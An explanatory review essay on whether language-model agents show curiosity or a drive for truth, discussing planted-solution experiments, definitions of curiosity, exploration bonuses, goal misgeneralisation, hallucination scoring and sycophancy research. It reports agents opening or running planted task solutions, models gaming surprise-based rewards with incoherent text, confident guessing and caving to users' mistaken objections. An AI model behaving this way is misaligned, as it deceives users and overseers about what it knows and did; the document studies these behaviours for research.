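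The researchers used three sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench has general computer tasks, SWE-Bench has bugs to fix in real software, and AppWorld has everyday chores such as managing messages. In AppWorld the solution was a command, and the help page stated that it returned the complete solution to the task. The table shows how often two models came across the solution, and how often they then opened or ran it, as percentages of all attempts.

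| Tasks | Model | Saw the solution | Opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 |

Engländer and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution, in the attempts where they left it alone. It found no sign that they suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, more than 96 per cent of these attempts never mentioned the solution. A few agents, at most 4.9 per cent in any group, wrote that they would rather solve the task themselves. Written reasoning may not show everything that shapes an agent's choice, and training against cheating could have led a model to ignore answer sheets without comment. But giving the file a name that meant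 it should be read first made no real difference, and neither did calling it "README.md", which agents open routinely.

The agents were able to use the solution. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so in 95 per cent of attempts. On Terminal-Bench, asking it to reflect on what it had seen, right when it found the solution, raised the rate from 37 to 53 per cent. More reasoning also raised the rate there, from 11 per cent at the lowest setting to 37 at the highest. Adding a file-editing tool made the agents better at repairing software and less likely to look at the solution.

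The researchers say the agents lack "environmental curiosity". But the solution was useful, so agents had a reason to look at it even without valuing knowledge for its own sake. The experiment therefore tests whether agents notice unexpected information that would help them. An intrinsic interest would have given them an additional reason to look, so the low rates are some evidence against a strong one. The rates also varied a great deal between kinds of task, from about a third or a half of attempts to almost none. A general wish to find things out shouldn't depend so much on whether the answer is in a file or behind a command.

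Better models may not close the gap by themselves. GLM-4.7 opened the solution more often than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench (50 per cent against 35) but less often on AppWorld (0.3 per cent against 2.5). Engländer and colleagues also tried three methods of training agents to look, one of which removed files in the middle of a task and put them back, but none raised the rate.

### Four conditions and a fifth

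These studies use the word "curiosity" for asking questions, for exploring and for noticing. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose a stricter use. One of the team is Schmidhuber, whose work on rewarding surprise and then learning began the engineering tradition, and they take their conditions from that tradition. An agent is curious if it meets the first four:

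1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predicting its own output doesn't count.
2. Its predictions improve during the task, because of what it observes there.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts beyond the context window, which is the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once.

A fifth condition, for what they call open-ended curiosity, is that the agent chooses for itself what to predict. An agent that runs its own experiments on a material someone gave it can meet the first four conditions without meeting the fifth.

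In their example, two agents investigate a new material. One generates many varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds each failure to its notes. The other, which is the only one to meet the conditions, keeps a few competing hypotheses, predicts the outcome of every possible experiment under each, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish them. It then uses the result to revise its hypotheses and choose the next experiment.

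They conclude that current language-model agents resemble the first. The agents "explore stochastically", meaning they vary their output and take in more text but never deliberately improve a model of their surroundings. Some agents keep notes on past failures or a library of useful programs, but they don't score their predictions, so they can't choose actions to predict better. Systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve produce impressive research results, but people still decide what problems these systems work on, so the systems don't meet the fifth condition either.

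The conditions seem well chosen for engineering, but the fourth is an odd part of a definition of curiosity. A man with severe amnesia can hear a knock, wonder who is at the door, satisfy his curiosity by opening it, and forget the visitor ten minutes later. His curiosity seems normal even though his learning is impaired. The third condition is the most relevant to motive, but it doesn't settle whether an agent seeks knowledge as an end or as a means.

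### Does reading count as learning?

Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections. The most serious is that models do learn within the context window, since an agent's predictions become more accurate as it collects observations, even though its weights stay the same. They partly concede this, replying that such learning can satisfy the first two conditions but doesn't make the agent choose actions for the sake of learning. The improvement also disappears when the observations drop out of the window.

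They are right to concede this, and it weakens their frequent description of a language model as sampling from a fixed distribution. They describe it that way because the function that turns text into predictions never changes. But the rule for estimating the bias of the coin in box C never changes either, and someone who applies it to a growing record of tosses is learning about the coin. Applying a fixed rule to changing input can be a good way to learn, so the verdict depends on the third and fourth conditions.

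Whether agents fail the third criterion depends on what they do, which their design doesn't settle. Amayuelas and colleagues say that if the relevant computation might be hidden inside a network, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the system lacks it. By that standard, their claim that prompting can't repair the failure looks too strong. In the planted-solution study, a single sentence about reflecting changed what agents looked at, though the study didn't show that they looked in order to learn.

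Experiments show that learning in context can guide curiosity if researchers train a system for it. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict what would happen in a game from the moves so far, then froze it. They trained a second network to choose moves. Its reward for each observation was how much worse the frozen network predicted later events when that observation was hidden. One game was Mastermind, where the player guesses a secret code of coloured pegs. In a noisy version, where pegs of one colour gave meaningless feedback, networks rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while those rewarded for learning still did well.

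The method works only if the player's moves leave the situation unchanged, as a guess in Mastermind leaves the code unchanged. It would fail in a maze, where seeing that it is in chamber four helps an agent predict which chamber comes next. The agent would be rewarded for this even if it already knew the whole maze and so learned nothing. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no finite calculation from the frozen network's predictions can measure information gain correctly in every environment of this kind. They also used networks trained for each game, so their result shows that learning in context could drive curiosity, but is little evidence of whether it does so in a general language model.

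The second objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary but not enough, and cite the planted-solution study by Engländer and colleagues as evidence that agents don't measurably improve their predictions. Their answer is correct in principle, but the study is weaker evidence than they suggest because it counted opened files and did not test the agents' predictions. An agent might learn a lot about how a program behaves while ignoring a file beside it.

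The third objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights in response to experience. The reply is that this training usually ends before anyone uses the model, whereas curiosity has to work at the moment of choosing. This reply is fair for the second condition. It matters less for the question of motive, because past training could leave a model with a lasting tendency to seek information, much as natural selection did in animals. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that research on training models to learn quickly once in use complicates the issue.

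### Testing without looking inside

For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for each of the first four conditions:

- The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and the researchers score the prediction.
- The researchers show the agent a chosen set of observations and check whether it then predicts new cases better than an identical agent that didn't see them.
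- The agent chooses between actions of similar value to the task. It should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should vanish when the researchers switch off the internal signal that rewards learning.
- The researchers clear the agent's context window. Its predictions should stay accurate if its stored notes survive, and get worse if they delete the notes too.

A current agent might well pass several of these tests. A language model that has read the results of a hundred tosses should predict the next one better than a model that hasn't, and an agent that writes its findings to a file could recover them after a reset. The tests could therefore support a more favorable conclusion than the one Amayuelas and colleagues draw from the designs.

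Only the third test bears on motive, but it is both too easy and too hard to pass. If "value to the task" means immediate reward, a planner that cares only about points could pass, because it will try the unknown lever when it has pulls left. The one-choice version of the Horizon Task would close this gap. An ordinary language model also has no separate curiosity signal that anyone could switch off, so it could never pass that part of the test, even if it had a real preference for information. Researchers could instead measure how much task reward the model gives up to take the more informative action. They would also need to repeat the test on many subjects and swap the order of the options, since some models stay with whichever comes first.

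A test of whether a model seeks information for its own sake must avoid suggesting a goal. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) gave models an objective, such as exploring a debate about what "we should" do, and measured how strongly each model judged a given point to be worth finding out. The models had different preferences, but each was judging what would serve its assigned objective, so the scores measure instrumental interest at most.

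### Rewarding models for unusual answers

Some researchers do add a curiosity bonus when they train language models, but what the bonus rewards is often variety. The method in *CDE* (2025), short for "curiosity-driven exploration", rewards a model for sentences that the model itself finds surprising. The measure is perplexity,

perplexity = 2^(average of log₂(1/p))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote. If every word had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every word had one in sixteen, it is 16. The total reward is then

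total = r + the smaller of |r|/κ and α × perplexity

where r is the reward for the task, α sets the scale of the bonus and κ limits it. With κ at 4, a right answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.25. A wrong answer worth −1 can recover at most a quarter of a point, and recovers less if the model wrote it confidently. This discourages a model from settling too early on one way of answering, which is a sensible aim. But a model can find its own sentence surprising without having found out anything about the world.

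According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), some bonuses of this kind reward surprising words as if they were real exploration, and a model can raise its score by writing incoherent text. This is the noisy TV problem again, except that the model produces the noise itself. The cap on the bonus in *CDE* limits how much a model can gain this way. The survey also lists a method that rewards a model only for certainty about its own answers, so "intrinsic motivation" covers rewarding both doubt and confidence.

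Other bonuses depend on more than single words. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several, including one based on random network distillation and others that reward answers whose meaning differs from earlier ones. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures how unusual an answer is from the model's internal activity, so odd wording alone should be less likely to earn a bonus. All of these bonuses score the answer, and none measures whether the model has learned anything.

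*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for what it looked up while searching for paragraphs to answer questions. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 if it had retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The bonus produced less improvement than rewarding correct answers alone, though the comparison isn't quite fair because a memory fault stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. Even without the fault, a model could have received the bonus for fetching irrelevant paragraphs, because the bonus rewarded being different from other attempts.

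### Systems that reward learning

Amayuelas and colleagues describe three systems that come much closer to meeting their conditions. One, WorldLLM, keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds, and a language model revises them as results come in. The agent gets no reward for any task and goes where its hypotheses predict badly. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate, as it was in the grid and car experiments. Another, SENSEI, trains a world model and sends the agent where that model has the most reducible uncertainty, though its designers fix in advance what counts as interesting.

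AutoDiscovery applies the idea to real data. A language model states how strongly it believes a hypothesis, the system runs an experiment on the data, and the model states its belief again. The larger the change, the larger the system's reward. By the Kullback-Leibler measure, a result that raised the model's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent would earn about 0.53 bits, and no change would earn nothing. The system also chooses its own questions, within data that people supply, so it comes closest of the three to meeting the fifth condition. However, the reward depends only on the stated beliefs, so a badly designed experiment that persuaded the model of something false would earn as much as a good one that taught it something true.

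In each of these systems, the preference for learning comes from components that designers built around or alongside a language model. WorldLLM would presumably keep testing hypotheses without a task, because its reward depends on prediction error. Nothing in these results suggests that the language model would keep investigating without that reward.

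## Does training for other goals produce a general drive for truth?

Even if training doesn't reward a language model for finding things out, it can produce tendencies that nobody intended. At least four outcomes seem possible:

- The model looks for information only while that helps with its task, and stops when it no longer pays.
- The model has a habit of looking, which it picked up on certain kinds of task. The habit continues when looking stops paying, but doesn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks.
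- The model has a general drive to find out what is true, on any subject and without reward.
- The model has learned to talk about truth, for example by praising evidence and admitting uncertainty, whatever it does when it has a chance to find something out.

An experiment could tell these apart. Suppose a model solves puzzles with access to a folder of notes, and loses a small part of its score for each note it opens. For some puzzles the notes contain hints, and for others the experimenters truthfully tell the model that the notes are about something else. Only half the puzzles resemble tasks from the model's training. The table shows when each kind of model should open the notes.

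| What training produced | Familiar task, useful notes | New task, useful notes | Familiar task, useless notes | New task, useless notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry that stops when it doesn't pay | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A habit tied to familiar tasks | Yes | Seldom | Yes | Seldom |
| A general drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Models could talk about valuing truth whichever of these patterns they show, so this way of speaking needs a separate test. Researchers could ask many models how much they value truth, then check whether those that express the most enthusiasm open more notes.

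A model might also open useless notes because it mistakenly expects them to help, so the experimenters would have to repeat the test many times. That expectation should fade as the notes keep failing to help, whereas a drive should last, as the appeal of exploring lasts in animals when no food follows. To separate a drive for truth from a taste for new text, the experimenters could offer a note of doubtful accuracy that is easy to get and a checked one that is harder to get. Nobody seems to have run this whole experiment on a language model, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

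### Learning to explore

Agents can learn to explore without a curiosity bonus. In 2016, one research group at DeepMind and another at Berkeley and OpenAI trained networks on many different slot-machine problems, with the machines' payouts as the only reward. After training, the researchers fixed the networks' weights and gave them new machines. The networks tried these out and moved towards the better ones. Amayuelas and colleagues describe this line of research, called meta-reinforcement learning, as training a system to carry out its own learning method once it is in use.

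The two-lever problem shows why this works. With two pulls left, trying the unknown lever first is the better plan, so training over thousands of such games, each with a new unknown lever, will favour networks that try it first.

It also shows how a drive might develop. If every training game had at least two pulls, a network driven only by points and a network driven to try unknown levers for their own sake would make the same first move and earn the same reward. They would differ only in a game with one pull, where trying the unknown lever loses 0.1 points on average. If one training game in a thousand had only one pull, the habit would lower the average score by 0.0001 points per game, so there would be very little pressure to change it.

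Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, applied a similar idea to language models. They trained models on records of interaction with many tasks that called for different strategies, and the models then did better on unseen tasks without further changes to their weights. This is good evidence that skill at gathering information can be general. Despite the title, it isn't evidence of a general drive. Gathering information was a way to succeed at the tasks, so a model that would stop once doing so no longer helped could do just as well.

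### More keys than chests

An agent can also come to pursue something that merely went along with reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it in several simple games. (Orseau, who proposed the knowledge-seeking agent, was on the team.)

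One of the games is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent sees the screen and picks up any key it reaches. When it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Opening a chest earns a reward, but picking up a key does not. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

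The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The detours reduced its reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last chest is 10 steps away, fetching the spare keys first adds 30 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Going straight to the chest is worth about 0.90, and fetching the keys first is worth about 0.67.

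Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests, which made keys an easier goal to learn. Their explanation provides the best argument for expecting a general drive to find things out. For a model that solves problems, information is somewhat like a key, because it usually comes before the reward and makes the reward possible. If training always left the model short of information, it might learn to collect as much as it could and keep doing so even when most of it was useless.

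The argument depends on the agent's mistake rarely showing up during training. In another of the games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. But agents did far better when the coin had been in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains more generally that agents can learn a substitute goal when situations that distinguish it from the real one are rare in training. Its remedy is to train agents to limit their worst shortfall from the best possible result, instead of maximising their average reward. This made misgeneralisation less common but did not eliminate it. Real folders and websites are full of material that doesn't matter, so a language model probably gets plenty of practice at ignoring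 it.

Even if a model acquired a substitute goal, that goal might not be truth. The agent in the maze pursued keys, not everything it could pick up, and a model might similarly learn to pursue search results or passing tests. The coin agent had no single clear goal. The part that estimated how much reward to expect gave the highest value to touching the wall at the end of the level, while the part that chose its moves kept going right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

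### The comparison with evolution

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet people care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. Curiosity could be another such motive, since simulations by Singh and colleagues showed how a taste for exploring can help a limited agent. If evolution made people want to know things because inquiry was useful, perhaps training could do the same in agents.

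However, evolution can influence an animal's individual decisions only through genes, for example with a built-in reward for exploring. Training adjusts the weights that produce each decision, so it can teach a model when to look things up without giving it an inner reward for knowing. The simulations searched among possible rewards, whereas ordinary training changes the policy itself.

Animals also keep what they learn. A young rat doesn't know which parts of its surroundings will matter later, so learning about all of them can be useful. A language model usually loses what it learned when a task ends, so training seldom rewards it for finding information that doesn't help with that task. This difference is smaller for agents that keep notes between tasks.

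Evolution seems to have given people many separate kinds of curiosity rather than a strong general desire for truth. If training worked exactly as evolution did, it would most likely produce a model that found some questions interesting and others dull.

### A habit that depends on the task

The evidence from agents at work fits a habit better than a general drive. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents would come across them, and also tested whether an agent's training affected how often it used them. They trained separate copies of one model on general computer tasks, software repair and everyday chores. On software repair, the copy trained on it opened the solution in 21.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 14.8 per cent for the copy trained on general tasks. On general tasks the order was reversed, with 50.3 per cent for the copy trained on them and 47.5 per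 cent for the copy trained on software repair. They conclude that curiosity does not transfer from one field to another.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The software repair figures come from a single training run. On the general tasks, the copy trained on them also came across the solution more often, in 79.7 per cent of attempts against 72.9 for the other copy. When they did see it, both copies opened it about equally often (roughly 63 and 65 per cent of the time). So the training made a clear difference on at most one of the two sets of tasks.

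The kind of task mattered much more. The copy trained on general tasks opened the solution in about half its attempts at those tasks, but in only 15 per cent on software repair and 6 per cent on chores. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations agents learn from are part of the cause. In a demonstration, an expert runs a command and gets roughly the result the expert was looking for. An agent trained on thousands of these learns to fetch what it expects and gets little practice at noticing anything unexpected.

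### Why guessing pays

Some arguments against a drive for truth concern what models say, which is different from what they believe or want to know. Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday. The model has an accurate belief if it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. It speaks honestly if it admits that it doesn't know. It wants to find out if it looks for the date when it can. A person can want the truth and still lie about it, as a spy might, or honestly admit ignorance without being curious about the answer.

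Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests discourage honesty of this kind. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at the birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so a model scores better by guessing, however little it knows. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked graded answers only as right or wrong.

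Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's guess has a probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 3 only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the paper, reports two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show the score per 100 questions with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.

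| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older o4-mini ranks higher under the usual scoring, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

OpenAI argues that benchmarks encourage models to invent answers indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models that raise their scores and so end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, they expect the model at that stage to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The model has learned what a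 birthday looks like, but no pattern would let it work out a particular person's.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, tests a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers each question twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. On 4,326 questions, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all made fewer errors with this method, but they also got fewer questions right. GPT-5, for example, fell from 49 per cent correct to 42. When the instructions announced a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

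Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, which is worse than if they had refused every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. It is unclear from the scores whether the models were too sure of their answers or had learned to answer regardless of how sure they were.

The test results also don't show whether the models wanted to find out, because the test measures answers rather than searching. Even under the usual scoring, a model with a search engine has a good reason to use it, since right answers earn points, but it has no reason to admit it doesn't know if the search fails. The scoring argument is therefore strong evidence about honest speech and weaker evidence about curiosity. The scoring may still affect curiosity indirectly, because a model that earns nothing for recognising its ignorance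 gets less practice at it, and an agent that can't tell what it doesn't know will find it hard to be curious.

### Agreeing with people

Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises research showing that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A model can therefore get a higher rating by agreeing with a mistaken rater than by giving the right answer. Researchers call this sycophancy. It became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes the withdrawal and a later training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

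*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often a user's mistaken opinion changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 32.8 per cent of the questions that passed the researchers' screening when the user stated a wrong opinion once, and on 38.6 per cent when the user objected without giving a reason. Such objections changed only 10.7 per cent of answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.8 per cent for Gemma-2-9B-it. All three models changed their answers more often when the user repeated the opinion over several turns than when the user stated it once.

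These are small models from 2024, so the rates can't be applied to the largest current ones, and the differences between the three suggest that training matters a lot. A model may also change its answer for reasons other than the user's objection. If, to use invented numbers, a model changes 10 answers in 100 when the user objects and 6 in 100 when the user says something neutral, only four of the changes are due to the objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven commercial models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, accounts for this by pairing each exchange with a control that differs only in the user's line.

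Sycophancy doesn't always involve facts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four recent models in their ordinary apps and through the interface programmers use. One measure uses pairs of accounts of the same personal conflict, one from each side. A model that tells both people they are in the right is agreeing with whoever is writing, and researchers can detect this without deciding who was at fault.

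Sycophancy may also come from training language models to be warm. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, whose title states that such training can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

An agent with a strong drive for truth would change its answer only when it had a reason to. An objection can itself be a reason if the person is likely to know the answer. But a model that changes its answer after an objection with no argument on a third of questions doesn't behave like such an agent, at least in conversation. It may still represent the right answer internally and say something else, so sycophancy, like guessing, is better evidence about what a model says than about what it believes.

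### Truth as a written aim

Some developers now ask their models to seek the truth, instead of hoping that truth-seeking will develop from training for other goals. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, lists truth-seeking among their values. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence where it leads and to examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. OpenAI's Model Spec has included a section on seeking the truth together with the user. According to OpenAI's article on hallucination, the Model Spec also states that it is better for a model to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Musk has often said that xAI wants its Grok models to be maximally truth-seeking. His argument that a maximally curious AI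 would spare humanity is disputed.

OpenAI's rule about uncertainty concerns honest speech. Anthropic's request to examine convenient conclusions concerns accurate belief. It doesn't require curiosity, since a model could follow it perfectly on the questions people asked and never raise one of its own. Musk's stated ambition and Anthropic's hope that Claude will care about understanding the truth are closer to a wish to find things out.

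The *Nature* experiment partly tests the three companies' commitments to honest speech, since it included a model from each. All three models answered too often when the instructions set a high penalty for errors. Their successors may do better. OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking is hard to test exactly because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

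There is no direct test of whether any of these models wants to find out what is true. Asking a model won't settle the question, because training it on a document that praises truth-seeking is likely to make it describe itself as a truth-seeker, whether or not it is one. A developer could use the folder of notes to compare copies of a model from before and after such training. If the trained copy wrote more warmly about truth but opened no more of the useless notes, the training would have changed only its language.
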